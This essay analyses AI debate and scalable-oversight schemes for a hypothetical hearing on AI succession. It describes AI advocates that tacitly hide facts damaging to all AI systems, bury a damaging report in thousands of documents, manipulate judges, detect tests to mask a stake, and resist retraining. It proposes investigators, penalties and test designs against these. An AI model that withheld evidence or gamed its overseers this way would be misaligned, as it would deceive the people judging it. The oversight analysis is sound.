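The last row shows successful judge hacking. When most judges are likely to be wrong, a majority vote makes the wrong verdict more likely, and a unanimous panel would falsely reassure the public. The example assumes that the judges' weakness helps the wrong side. If both advocates could exploit it equally well, some of the damage would cancel out, which is another reason to want advocates of equal ability.

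It is hard to say how independent judges are in practice. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine leading AI models from seven families on questions about what one sentence implies about another. Together they gave only about as much information as two independent judges. Choosing models from different companies therefore removes much less shared error than one might expect. People have more varied experiences than AI models do, but a panel of software engineers from one city might not be much more independent than a set of models. Even a panel drawn from every country would be all human, so it could not cancel out a bias in favour of human rule.

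Votes produced the highest accuracy in Carro's experiment, at 62.5% for a simple majority and 65.3% when more confident judges counted for more. These percentages are consistent with 72 group decisions. On that count, the debate added 14 correct decisions under both methods, and weighting's advantage was two correct decisions both before and after the debate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists confidence weighting among its open research questions. In a hearing, weighting would give an advocate a reason to make its supporters feel certain, whether or not they had grounds to be.

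Talking to one another did not improve the judges' accuracy, which was 63.0% before discussion and 62.2% after, though the groups had at most ten minutes. *Judicial error by groups and individuals*, a study of how judges reach verdicts in criminal cases, found that panels of three made fewer errors than judges sitting alone. Discussion reduced errors in difficult cases but not in simple ones. Succession is surely a difficult case, so a longer discussion might help.

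Discussion can also make people conform. When Carro and colleagues required panels of three identical AI judges to agree, the judge in the minority changed its answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority. Agreement made these panels less accurate. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, however, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. A human panel could vote secretly before discussing the case, vote again afterward, and publish both results. If the second vote was much more lopsided, the public could ask what new argument had come up during the discussion.

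### Letting the AI systems settle their disagreement

Some researchers think the adversarial format itself is the mistake. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapt an idea from human mediation. Two AI systems answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument, looks for the "crux" (the premise or step on which the disagreement depends), and decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other one. After up to five turns, a judge reads the exchange.

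The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two systems had initially answered correctly. The judges were weaker AI models that could rarely answer the questions alone. They were right 62.1% of the time after a collaborative exchange and 49.2% after a debate in which the systems had to defend their first answers.

A judge's accuracy is roughly *T* + *Dr*, where *T* is the chance that the two systems end up agreeing on the truth, *D* is the chance that they still disagree, and *r* is the judge's chance of picking the right side of a disagreement. In a debate the systems always disagree, so *T* is 0, *D* is 1, and accuracy is roughly *r*, which is close to one half for a judge who cannot follow the arguments. When the systems are allowed to change their positions, they can correct each other, which can help a weak judge.

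A drawback of the same method is that the judge almost stopped judging for itself. The systems agreed at least 96% of the time, and the judge adopted their answer in 605 of 607 such cases. When both systems settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge nearly always accepted it. The method depends on the systems being honest and reasoning reliably, which could not be taken for granted in a succession hearing. Its advantage also disappeared with stronger AI judges, which did slightly better with debate.

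Other comparisons in the experiment make collaboration look less impressive. Judges who read two independent cases were right 57.0% of the time, which was also better than debate. Anyone who had always accepted the answer of the more accurate system in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time without any discussion, but this works only if people already know which system is better.

Collaboration could still be useful before a succession hearing. The two AI systems might together list the facts they agree on and the cruxes of their remaining disagreement, much as Mazur's referee helped opposing experts narrow their dispute over power lines. Assigned advocates could then argue about the cruxes in front of the human judges. But if the systems also collaborated on the question of succession itself, neither would be assigned to defend the unpopular answer. If they agreed, the judges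 would in effect have a single adviser and would probably follow its recommendation.

### When nobody has the answer key

A succession hearing has no known right answer, so its organisers could measure only whether verdicts changed for reasons that should not matter. For example, one group of judges might read the case for succession in its original style and the case against in plain prose, while another group read the case for in plain prose and the case against in its original style. If the two groups' verdicts differed much, style would be partly responsible.

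A shift of the size found in the detective debates would create a gap of about 17 points between the test's two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the organisers would need around 130 judges in each group, so a panel of twelve would be too small to show whether style had influenced its decision. They could ask several hundred members of the public to read the exchange and vote separately from the official panel. Stable votes would ease concerns about style and order, but would not rule out an error that nearly everyone shared.

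It is also unclear whether higher stakes would make judges more or less accurate. The detective judges had 50 cents at risk, and the COVID-19 judges spent about eleven minutes on each claim. People deciding who should govern would presumably read more carefully, ask more questions and want time to think. But they would also have stronger feelings about the answer, and the advocates would have weeks to persuade them instead of a few hundred words. The AI systems in these experiments were older than the best ones available in late 2026, and a hearing on succession might use advocates more persuasive than any of them.

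The results probably transfer best to specific factual claims about a particular handover, where organisers can separate these out. In the detective study, participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Those participants may have been more careful, or the evidence in these stories may have happened to point the right way. Still, it seems sensible to direct judges towards things they can check, such as whether inspectors rebuilt 1,000 taxpayers' accounts without the AI system.

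The organisers could test the panel's forecasting on practice cases whose outcomes the judges don't know. They might choose obscure past decisions to hand a public service to a private contractor, and have two AI advocates argue about whether the government would be able to take it back. If the panel was right in 14 cases out of 20, it should have only modest confidence in its forecast about taking power back from an AI government, especially since a contractor is much easier to dismiss. Practice cases like these could not test the panel's judgement on whether people have a right to govern themselves badly.

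## When both advocates gain from the same silence

Even careful judges can weigh only the evidence that reaches them. In the experiments described so far, the AI debaters defended opposite answers and had no obvious reason to protect each other. But in a succession hearing, both advocates would be AI systems, and some facts could be bad for AI systems whichever side won. For instance, tests might show that AI advice about handover changes when someone slightly rewords the question. Publishing those tests could discredit both advocates and lead governments to stop consulting systems like them.

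Advocates who argue opposite sides can still have a shared interest, meaning an outcome they both prefer. Economists have worked out fairly precisely what rivals disclose when they have a shared interest and when they don't.

### When rivalry brings everything out

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They assumed that disclosures could be verified, so no one could forge evidence. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the central condition in *Competition in Persuasion* (2011), all the relevant facts come out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants the judge to know it.

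Judges can sometimes learn the truth from a single advocate. Suppose an AI company has a score from 0 to 10 on an honesty test, can prove it, and wants the judges to think it is high. A company with a 10 will publish it. The judges then know that a silent company has at most a 9, so a company with a 9 will publish too, and the same reasoning continues down to 0. But this works only if the judges know that the company has a score and which way it wants to mislead them. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between advocates may be unnecessary when judges are this shrewd and well informed, and that it isn't generally enough to make up for a lack of these qualities.

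Strongly opposed interests make the judge's task easier. If one party wants the score to look high and the other wants it to look low, one of them will publish it whatever it is, so the judge does not have to work out who is hiding what. The same is true of two advocates who care only about the verdict, because any fact that matters to the verdict helps one of them, and that advocate wants the judges to know it.

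People can reveal less than theory predicts even when their interests are completely opposed. In an experiment reported in *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021), a receiver guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a box of three red balls and seven blue ones. One sender earned money if the guess was red. This sender could use a detector that always reported the right colour, a noisy one that also reported red for a fifth of the blue balls, or none. In some rounds, a second sender, who earned money if the guess was blue, then chose a detector as well. In theory, the first sender should anticipate this and choose the accurate detector. Receivers learned more from two senders than from one, but much less than everything. First senders still chose the noisy detector most often, and it earned them as much as the accurate one because the other players did not always punish its use.

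Milgrom and Roberts's condition fails more seriously when a fact hurts both parties, because then neither wants the judge to know it. Evidence that AI advice on succession is unreliable could be such a fact, but it would help the advocate against succession in one way, since a system that gives unreliable advice about power would seem a poor choice to hold it. Whether that advocate would disclose the evidence depends on how much it stood to gain in the hearing and lose outside it.

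### A small stake outside the verdict

Suppose each advocate's payoff is its chance of winning, minus a penalty *k* if the damaging fact comes out. If the fact stays hidden, the two payoffs add up to 1, because one side must win. If it comes out, they add up to 1 − 2*k*. The penalty means the hearing is not a constant-sum game, so both advocates can gain by staying silent about the fact.

An advocate will disclose a fact only if doing so raises its chance of winning by more than *k*. If *k* is 0.2, the advocate will withhold a fact that would raise its chance by 0.15, because disclosing it would lower its payoff by 0.05, but will disclose one that would raise its chance by 0.25, for a net gain of 0.05. The judges would therefore hear the most decisive facts but miss some other important ones.

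The advocates do not need to agree to stay silent. Members of a price-fixing cartel have to watch one another, because each could profit by secretly cutting its price. Neither advocate would gain by breaking the silence, so neither has to trust the other or even know that the other has the same stake. Bentham's Bulldog suggested that investigators could check for collusion among AI models before a handover. Investigators might read every message between two advocates and find nothing, because the advocates had no need to coordinate.

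Even an advocate that cared only about winning could have a stake like this if the organisers wrote the rules carelessly. Suppose the contest is even, and the damaging fact would lead the judges to dismiss both AI advocates and end the hearing without a winner 40% of the time. Revealing it would cut each advocate's chance of winning from 50% to 30%, which has the same effect as a *k* of 0.2. The organisers could fix this by counting an abandoned hearing as a win for the side against succession, whose advocate would then gain by raising the fact.

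A stake in what happens after the hearing is much harder to remove. An AI system might want governments to keep consulting AI, or want its developers not to retrain it. Developers could try to outweigh such aims by training the advocate to care more about winning. If it cared twice as much, an advocate with the same stake would disclose any fact that raised its chance of winning by more than 0.1, instead of 0.2. But it would also have more reason to hack the judges.

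Full disclosure can be stable in this model too. An advocate that is certain its opponent will reveal the fact loses nothing by also revealing it. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that in many such games the most informative outcome is an equilibrium even if every party would rather hide everything. They focus on the least informative equilibria, which the parties prefer. Organisers should probably expect those too, unless they give each advocate a reason to think the fact will come out anyway.

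### What judges can infer from silence

If neither advocate mentions reliability, the judges can still try to learn something from their silence. Suppose AI advice on the question is unreliable in 30 of 100 hearings and reliable in the other 70. The advocates know the truth in 80 of the hearings, so they know that the advice is reliable in 56 and unreliable in 24, and don't know either way in the other 20.

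If the advocates could prove that the advice was reliable, they would do so in all 56 hearings where they knew it. They would be silent in the other 44. In 24 of those they would be hiding that the advice was unreliable, and in 20 they would know nothing. The advice would also be unreliable in 6 of those 20, so after a silence the judges should put the chance of unreliable advice at 30 in 44, or 68%.

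If the advocates couldn't prove reliability, they would be silent in all 100 hearings, and the judges' estimate would stay at 30%.

A third party who wants to show that the advice is unreliable could also take part. If they found the evidence in 80% of the cases where it is unreliable, they would speak in 24 of the 100 hearings. Only 6 of the remaining 76 would involve unreliable advice, so the third party's silence would lower the estimated chance that the advice is unreliable to 8%.

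| Who could show what | Silent hearings in 100 | Silent hearings with unreliable advice | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates could prove reliability | 44 | 30 | 68% |
| Nobody could prove either | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| A third party could show unreliability | 76 | 6 | 8% |
| Advocates could prove reliability and a third party could show unreliability | 20 | 6 | 30% |

It would be very hard to prove that an AI system's advice on succession is reliable, because nobody has a list of right answers to compare it with. Showing that the advice is unreliable might be easier. If a system recommends handover when asked one way and opposes it when asked another, at least one of its answers is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Without a third party, the second row is therefore probably the closest to a real hearing.

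The judges could also overlook the shared interest and assume that the advocate against succession would have exposed any evidence of unreliable advice. They would then treat that advocate like the third party and lower their estimate to 8% when it should have stayed at 30%, leaving them worse informed than before the hearing.

This mistake seems likely, because people already trust silence too much in simpler settings. Wu and Ye describe earlier disclosure experiments in which parties successfully hid bad news because receivers were too optimistic about what they had not seen. They also cite an experiment by Sheth (2019) in which competition led senders to disclose more but did little to change how receivers interpreted silence. Organisers could give the judges a list of the facts that neither advocate would want to mention, so that the judges don't take silence about them as good news.

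### When rivals reveal less than partners would

Competitors can withhold information even when they would jointly gain from revealing it. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two drug companies. Each company's drug works well for 20% of consumers, independently of the other drug. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug seems better for them. The other half buy the better one only if they think it has more than a 50% chance of working well. Each company can let consumers find out whether its drug suits them, or reveal nothing.

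If both companies reveal nothing, the cautious half of consumers buy nothing and the companies split the other half, so each sells to 25%. If only one company reveals its results, it sells to the 20% for whom its drug works, and its silent rival sells to the consumers who always buy something but have learned that the first company's drug does not work for them.

| Share of consumers who buy a company's drug | Rival reveals nothing | Rival reveals its results |
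|---|---|---|
| Company reveals nothing | 25% | 40% |
| Company reveals its results | 20% | 34% |

Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever its rival does. Both end up with 25%, although each would have had 34% if both had revealed everything. A merged company would have informed the public better than the two rivals did.

The result changes if each company can test the other's drug. Each would then gladly reveal its rival's results, and consumers could learn everything. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalise this into a condition they call "Blackwell-connected". An environment meets it if each party, whatever the others have disclosed, can act alone to produce any more informative result that all of them could produce together. They prove that competition can never reveal less than collusion, whatever the parties want, if and only if the environment meets this condition. The main part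 of their proof is that if colluding parties would have revealed more, at least one of them must prefer the fuller result, and since that party could have produced it alone, it would already have done so.

Two advocates from different AI companies, each with access only to its own company's incident reports, would be in the same position as the drug companies. An advocate that released its reports would look worse than a silent rival, even if both companies had similar records. Requiring both companies to disclose their reports to both advocates would largely solve this.

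But equal access does not solve the problem of a shared interest. The theorem guarantees only that competing advocates will reveal at least as much as colluding ones. If colluding advocates would hide the evidence that AI advice is unreliable, the theorem allows competing advocates to hide it too.

Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that no party can drown out what another has revealed, for instance by sending many useless messages. Their judge takes in every message without effort. Human judges can't, so an AI advocate could hide one damaging report among ten thousand harmless ones, technically disclosing it while making sure that nobody read it. Limiting the length of speeches would not prevent this, because the advocate could put the report in an appendix. The organisers could require each advocate to list the ten documents that most damage confidence in AI advice, and penalise an advocate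 if investigators later found a more damaging document that it had left out.

The theorem also requires the parties to disclose simultaneously. When they take turns, a party may withhold something it would like the judge to know, because revealing it would provoke the other side into revealing something worse. Suppose the same audit caught both advocates inventing sources. Either could use the audit to embarrass the other, but would expect the other to retaliate in the next round. The two could deter each other in this way for an entire hearing. Requiring both to file all their evidence in sealed envelopes before the first speech would remove much of the threat, though both would still have an interest in silence.

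### Whether more experts would help

An obvious response is to consult more AI systems, but the benefit depends on how the extra systems are biased. In *A model of expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan study a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn. The experts can't prove their claims, so the decision-maker has to judge those claims by the experts' motives. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. In the second case, a longer debate that allows rebuttal may even bring out the whole truth.

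AI advocates in a succession hearing have opposite biases about the verdict, so their rebuttals on that question are useful. But they may have the same bias about whether people should trust AI advice, and then a second advocate's agreement with the first would add nothing. Judges could easily miss this because agreement between opponents is usually strong evidence. If the prosecution and the defence both say that a witness is honest, a jury has good reason to believe them. Judges who applied the same rule to AI advocates could be most confident on the questions where the advocates' incentives were worst.

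Opposed experts are not always the best choice, even when they can prove what they say. Bhattacharya and Mukherjee (2013) found in *Strategic information revelation when experts compete to influence* that the best panel may consist of experts with identical agendas. Bhattacharya, Goltsman and Mukherjee (2017) explain when this happens in *On the Optimality of Diverse Expert Panels in Persuasion Games*. Suppose two experts each have a 60% chance, independently, of knowing the truth. If they want opposite things, only one of them is willing to report any particular truth, so the decision-maker hears it 60% of the time. If they want the same thing, both are willing to report a truth they like, so the decision-maker hears it 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²). They never report a truth they dislike, but the decision-maker can guess from their silence that the truth is probably unfavorable to them.

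Under fairly standard assumptions, a panel of experts with identical agendas does better than one with opposed agendas as long as the experts' chances of knowing the truth are independent. The more often the experts know and don't know the same things, the less a second expert on the same side adds, and above some level of correlation the opposed panel does better. Two copies of one AI model with the same files would have highly correlated knowledge, so it is probably right to assign them to opposite sides of the motion.

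On the reliability of AI advice, however, the organisers may already have a panel with identical agendas without having chosen one. Neither advocate would then report bad news, and the organisers would get the compensating advantage only if the advocates could have proved good news, as in the case where silence raised the judges' estimate to 68%.

Adding an opponent can make the existing advocate less forthcoming. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) study parties who each hold separate evidence and lose something by disclosing it, such as legal fees or a trade secret. An AI advocate with a word limit might lose room for other facts. In their example, the truth is equally likely to be either of two possibilities. One advocate alone discloses both conclusive proof and weaker evidence that makes its side 70% likely. With two advocates of opposite bias, each discloses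 only conclusive proof.

The judge ends up slightly worse off with two advocates than with one. Kartik and colleagues measure the judge's error as the average squared difference between the judge's estimate and the truth, which counts as 0 or 1. The error is 0.25 for a judge with no evidence, 0.1864 with one advocate, and 0.19 with two.

The reason is that silence hurts an advocate less when it has an opponent. When an advocate hides moderately good evidence to avoid the burden of presenting it, the judge assumes that the evidence is worse than it is. The advocate believes its own evidence, so it expects whatever the other side discloses to move the judge part of the way back towards the truth. In an earlier paper, *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, the same economists similarly found that each expert searches less for information when others are searching too.

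Another result from Kartik and colleagues applies more closely to two copies of an AI model reading the same files. If both advocates may hold the same piece of evidence and want opposite verdicts, each discloses strictly less than it would alone, even when disclosure takes no money or effort. When a lone advocate is silent, the judge suspects that it is hiding something bad for its side. When two opposed advocates are silent, the missing evidence might be bad for either, so the judge is less suspicious of both. Some judges would do better with one of these advocates than with both. Shin's argument for adversarial procedure assumed that disclosure took no money or effort, and Kartik and colleagues present their results as a qualification of that argument.

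The effect reverses when the penalty for hiding evidence exceeds the burden of disclosing it. An advocate that hides bad evidence then expects the other side's disclosures to correct the judge's overly favourable impression, which makes hiding less worthwhile. Each advocate discloses more because it has an opponent, and adding another advocate always helps the judge. Auditors, whistleblowers and legal duties to disclose can create such penalties. Kartik and colleagues mention American regulators' $70 million fine on the carmaker Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. Before adding a third or fourth AI system to a hearing, the organisers should therefore make sure that hiding evidence is heavily penalised.

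### What lawyers on both sides may want

Some critics think courts already have a shared interest of this kind. Lawyers on opposite sides of a case want opposite verdicts, but both earn more when the law is too complicated for anyone else to use. Benjamin Barton, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, argues that American judges naturally favour the interests of the legal profession because they all used to be lawyers. He thinks this bias has helped make American law excessively complex. Truth on the Market's *A nation of lawyers and judges* (2011), which summarises his book, adds that complicated and uncertain law makes more work for lawyers and is fun for judges.

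Opposing advocates can keep the same silence without agreeing to. Two lawyers may fight hard over the meaning of a clause, but neither has a reason to suggest that the legislature should have written a simpler one, and a judge who enjoys difficult legal problems may not notice the omission. Justinian's *The bias in favour of complexity*, a commentary on Barton's argument, quotes former New Zealand prime minister David Lange, who compared lawyers in favour of plain language to "a mob of turkeys hoping for an early Christmas".

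Truth on the Market also warns of "significant causation issues" in its summary. Law might be complicated because modern economies are complicated, and lawyers could profit from that complexity without having caused it. Clients also push against complexity, since they prefer short cases and small bills. Barton's argument is better as an illustration of how a shared interest could survive fierce competition than as proof that such an interest has shaped the law.

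AI advocates could have a similar interest in making the question of succession look complex. If the hearing convinced everyone that only an AI system could follow the arguments, governments would depend more on AI advice whichever side won. Neither advocate would have much reason to say that the question was simpler than it looked, or that a legislature could decide it without them. Both might also ignore Mowshowitz's preferred option of not building superintelligence at all, because neither side has a reason to raise it if the motion covers only whether AI should succeed humanity.

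Unlike the judges in Barton's courts, the hearing's judges would not come from the same profession as its advocates. Replacing the human panel with AI judges would remove that safeguard.

### Paying someone to find what hurts both sides

The condition in Milgrom and Roberts suggests the remedy. If neither advocate wants a certain kind of fact to come out, the organisers should add a party who does. Its job would be to find and publish evidence that the judges should not trust what the two advocates have told them. It would not argue for or against succession.

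The investigator's payment should depend on what it finds. Suppose again that there is a 30% chance that AI advice on the question is unreliable, and that the investigator would find proof 80% of the time if it were. A search would then succeed 24% of the time, so an investigator paid only for success would need a prize of at least 1/0.24 times the cost of the search to break even on average. If the search costs £1 million, the prize has to be about £4.2 million. Dewatripont and Tirole's case for paying advocates by results follows the same logic. The prize would be a small expense for a government deciding whether to give up power.

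The investigator's presence could also change what the advocates do. The fact from earlier would raise one advocate's chance of winning by 0.15 but impose a loss of 0.2 if it came out, so disclosing it lowers that advocate's payoff by 0.05. If an investigator will reveal the fact 80% of the time anyway, staying silent lowers the payoff by 0.04 on average, only 0.01 less than disclosing. A penalty of just over 0.0125 for getting caught would then make disclosure the better choice. The other advocate, which the fact would also hurt in the verdict, would need a penalty of about 0.09. An advocate might respond to penalties this small if its training had included them.

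Finding the right person for the job is hard. A rival AI company has the skills and a motive to expose a competitor's faults. It would have less reason to publicise faults that its own products shared, and those are the faults the advocates are most likely to hide together. A third AI system from any company raises the same doubt. It could still search documents under human direction, as long as nobody treated its failure to find anything as reassuring.

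People who compete with AI for work, such as civil servants and policy advisers, would have a stronger motive, as would campaign groups that want to stop the development of superintelligence. Like the advocates in *Partisan Advocates*, they might need less pay, but they would also be tempted to present one silly answer out of thousands as proof that AI advice is worthless. The organisers should therefore define in advance what counts as a finding. For example, they might call the advice unreliable if the recommendation reverses in more than 5% of rewordings that human readers agree keep the question's meaning.

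Employees of AI companies may know the most, but they probably also have the most to lose by speaking, including their jobs and valuable shares. A legislature could make it easier for them to speak by protecting and rewarding those who do.

A public audit office seems the best choice to lead the work. It could have the legal power to demand documents and run its own tests, and it would not depend on AI companies for income. Officials on fixed salaries may be content to find nothing, but the prize could help motivate them. The office could take tips from campaigners and company employees, and it could hire a second team to search different records independently. If each team had an 80% chance of finding proof, at least one would succeed 96% of the time, and silence from both would lower the judges' estimate from 30% to just under 2%. This is the advantage of experts with identical agendas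 that Bhattacharya and colleagues describe. That advantage would shrink if the teams used the same methods and missed the same things.

To decide how much to infer from silence, the judges would also need to know how good the investigators were. The organisers could test them by hiding 20 known faults in a practice set of AI systems and records. If the investigators found 16, their estimated success rate would be 80%, but with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The chance of unreliable advice after a silent hearing would then be between about 3% and 16%, or higher if real faults were harder to find than planted ones.

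When the investigator finds something, both AI advocates may attack the finding together. The judges would then hear two opponents agree that a human investigator had made a mistake. The AI judges tested by Jiang and colleagues found agreement between two systems convincing, and human judges might find it equally convincing. Human judges should know before the hearing starts that agreement between the advocates is weak evidence on this subject. They could also ask a human expert with no stake in the result to repeat the investigator's test.

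The remedy would be weakest against faults that only a very capable AI system could recognise. If human investigators had just a 10% chance of finding such a fault, a search that found nothing would lower the judges' estimate of the probability of a hidden fault only from 30% to 28%. The judges would learn almost nothing from the independent search about whether the advocates were hiding something.

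## Whether AI advocates on opposite sides lean the same way

Two advocates can leave out the same fact without deliberately hiding it. They may have been trained on much the same text, and so share an opinion about AI or a mistaken idea of how governments work. Penalties for hiding evidence don't prevent this, because an advocate can't disclose a fact it doesn't have or doesn't recognize as important.

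### Stakes, leanings and mistakes

Both advocates could skew the same way because they share an interest, as when both would lose something if a fact came out. They could also share a leaning towards one answer, picked up from similar training, whether or not that answer would benefit them. Or they could be making the same mistake, one they would make just as readily on a question unrelated to AI.

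Suppose both advocates tell the judges that officials could take a tax office back from an AI system within ninety days, when it would really take a year. The organisers could investigate by asking many fresh copies of each advocate how long it would take, changing one detail at a time.

| Change to the question | If the cause is a mistake | If it is a leaning | If it is a stake |
|---|---|---|---|
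| A private contractor runs the office instead of an AI system | Still too optimistic | More accurate | More accurate |
| The trial ended years ago, so the answer affects no AI system now | Still too optimistic | Still too optimistic | More accurate |

A system with a stake might detect the second test and keep its answers consistent. Consistent answers would therefore be only weak evidence that a system has no stake, but a change in its answers would be good evidence that it has one.

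Shared mistakes are the best documented of these causes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The figure was 0.78 after the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

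If three forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts gives an error variance (1 + 2*r*)/3 times that of a single forecaster. This reduces the typical error by only about 8% when *r* is 0.77, compared with about 32% when *r* is 0.2. The comparison with humans may exaggerate the difference, because the human figures come from other research and because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But an advocate can correct its opponent's mistake only if it doesn't share it, and these three models often made the same mistakes.

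### The weaker champion

A leaning could also make one side's advocate less persuasive. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this on questions with no agreed answer. They started with 300 questions, most of them moral dilemmas and some of them disputed matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked each of four models every question five times and treated the most common answer as the model's belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

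Every pair of models debated each question twice, swapping sides the second time. Each model had three turns of about 200 words, and in the main version both wrote at once. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged every debate twice, with the speeches in a different order each time. Carro and colleagues summarised the results with Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rating at 110.7, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at 12.9, GPT-4o at −35.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at −88.3.

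All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they already believed. In a version where the debaters took turns, Claude Sonnet 4 was about as persuasive as o3 when each defended its own belief, but it ranked well below o3 overall because it did much worse when arguing against its belief. If this holds for succession and both advocates favour the same answer, the other answer will be argued less persuasively, even when the advocates are copies of one model.

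The experiment also had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare individual arguments by the same debater. It rated the ones that contradicted the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one doesn't believe takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments.

A simpler explanation may be that many of the questions had a better side. One dilemma was whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than they have. The models presumably believed that the trainer should not, and a judge would probably agree, so a debater who argued for lying would lose however well it wrote. The judge chose the same answer to a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. Swapping sides made the contest fair between the models, but it did not separate the effect of a model's belief from the merits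 of the position it believed. Debates between models that disagreed would do that better. The experiment is a good reason to worry that one side would have a weaker advocate, but it doesn't show how much weaker.

These models were also not trained specifically for debate. Training like that of the DeepMind critics might make an advocate persuasive on either side.

### Assigned and sincere opponents

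People may respond differently to an assigned advocate than to a sincere one, even if both argue equally well. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments on this in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, people sat behind partitions in groups of four and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Each participant favoured a low sum and saw messages, all scripted by the experimenters, in which two others agreed and a third argued for a high sum. The third person's arguments were the same for all participants, but some believed they were that person's real opinion, while others knew that the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate.

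Participants who faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons supporting their original view.

In the second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) had groups discuss a management problem and then suggest solutions. They compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one known to agree with it. Only the sincere dissenter led people to suggest more solutions. The devil's advocate known to agree with the argument did no better than the other two, apparently because that person had been asked to make it.

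When a hearing assigns AI advocates to both sides, the judges know they are hearing advocacy. This should make them more careful, but it may also give them an excuse to dismiss arguments they dislike. A judge who opposes succession could hear an excellent case for it and discount it because the AI was assigned to argue that side.

The experiments differ from a hearing in two ways, though. Nemeth and colleagues counted and rated people's ideas but did not test whether people reached the right decision. Their participants also heard one dissenter against an apparent majority, whereas judges at a hearing would hear two assigned advocates and have to answer both.

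### Which way current models might lean

Nobody appears to have published a systematic survey of what AI models say about succession. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) is the closest measurement. It asked 241 models how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The answers centred on 10%. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher figures. Newer models gave answers that were more uniform but not higher, and almost all the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

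This forecast doesn't show what the models would prefer, since a system could think humans will probably lose power and still oppose it. The agreement is still a concern for a hearing, because two advocates that both start from 10% may not look hard for evidence that the true figure is 1% or 60%. They might also agree mostly because they have read the same surveys of human researchers.

If both advocates had training like Claude's against undermining human oversight, the one arguing for succession would probably be weaker. If they also had a stake in AI power, the one arguing against succession would have a reason to hold back. Both effects could be present in the same hearing, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

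Asking the systems directly might not settle which way they lean. When Carro and colleagues told models that the judge disagreed with them, the models often chose to argue the judge's side. They rarely argued against their own views when they knew nothing about the judge. If a government asked a system for its honest opinion on succession, the system might give the answer it expected the government to like.

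*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by recording what models choose instead of what they say they would choose. It tested twenty models from ten providers and found that all of them had similar preferences among questions and work tasks. The models almost always preferred questions designed to offer something like leisure over questions written by people. The paper describes many of these preferences as emergent, meaning that the aims of training do not easily explain them. The result suggests that rival companies' systems can develop the same leaning without anyone intending it, although a preference for pleasant questions has no obvious connection with power.

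### Whether AI systems favour one another

Some evidence suggests that models favour other AI systems' work. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of texts about the same item, one written by a person and one by an AI, and asked which item they would recommend. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The researchers also asked people to choose, to account for the possibility that the AI's text was simply better.

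| Item described by GPT-4 or by a person | Models choosing GPT-4's version | People choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific paper | 78% | 61% |
| Film | 70% | 58% |

The gap was smaller when GPT-3.5 wrote the texts, and it disappeared for films. The human figures are rough because only 13 people took part, six for each kind of item. Some models tended to pick whichever text came first, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders.

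A model could prefer AI-written text without favoring AI rule. Laurito and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which a familiar style leads a model to rate the contents more highly. The finding matters more for choosing judges, because an AI judge might underrate a case that a person had written.

The favouritism may not extend to AI systems in general. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) studied models that screen job applicants. *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, a summary from TRAILS, the research institute where Xu works, reports that a model may favour résumés it generated itself over those by humans or by competing AI systems. That looks more like a bias towards the model's own style than a bias towards other AI systems.

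Experiments on conformity give a similarly mixed picture. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) asked 12 models questions with known answers, after showing them the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when they knew nothing about the other participants, and 17.4% of the time when the others were described as AI assistants. When the others were described as human, the rate was 11.8%, which is not reliably different from 13.3%.

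But when the seven came from a different family of AI models, conformity fell to 6.9%. It fell further, to 4.2%, when the only difference was that the model belonged to "Group Blue" and the others to "Group Green". The models seem to have responded to almost any division between "us" and "them", not only to whether the others were AIs. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason before answering, conformity with unlabelled participants halved to 6.7% and most of the group effects disappeared.

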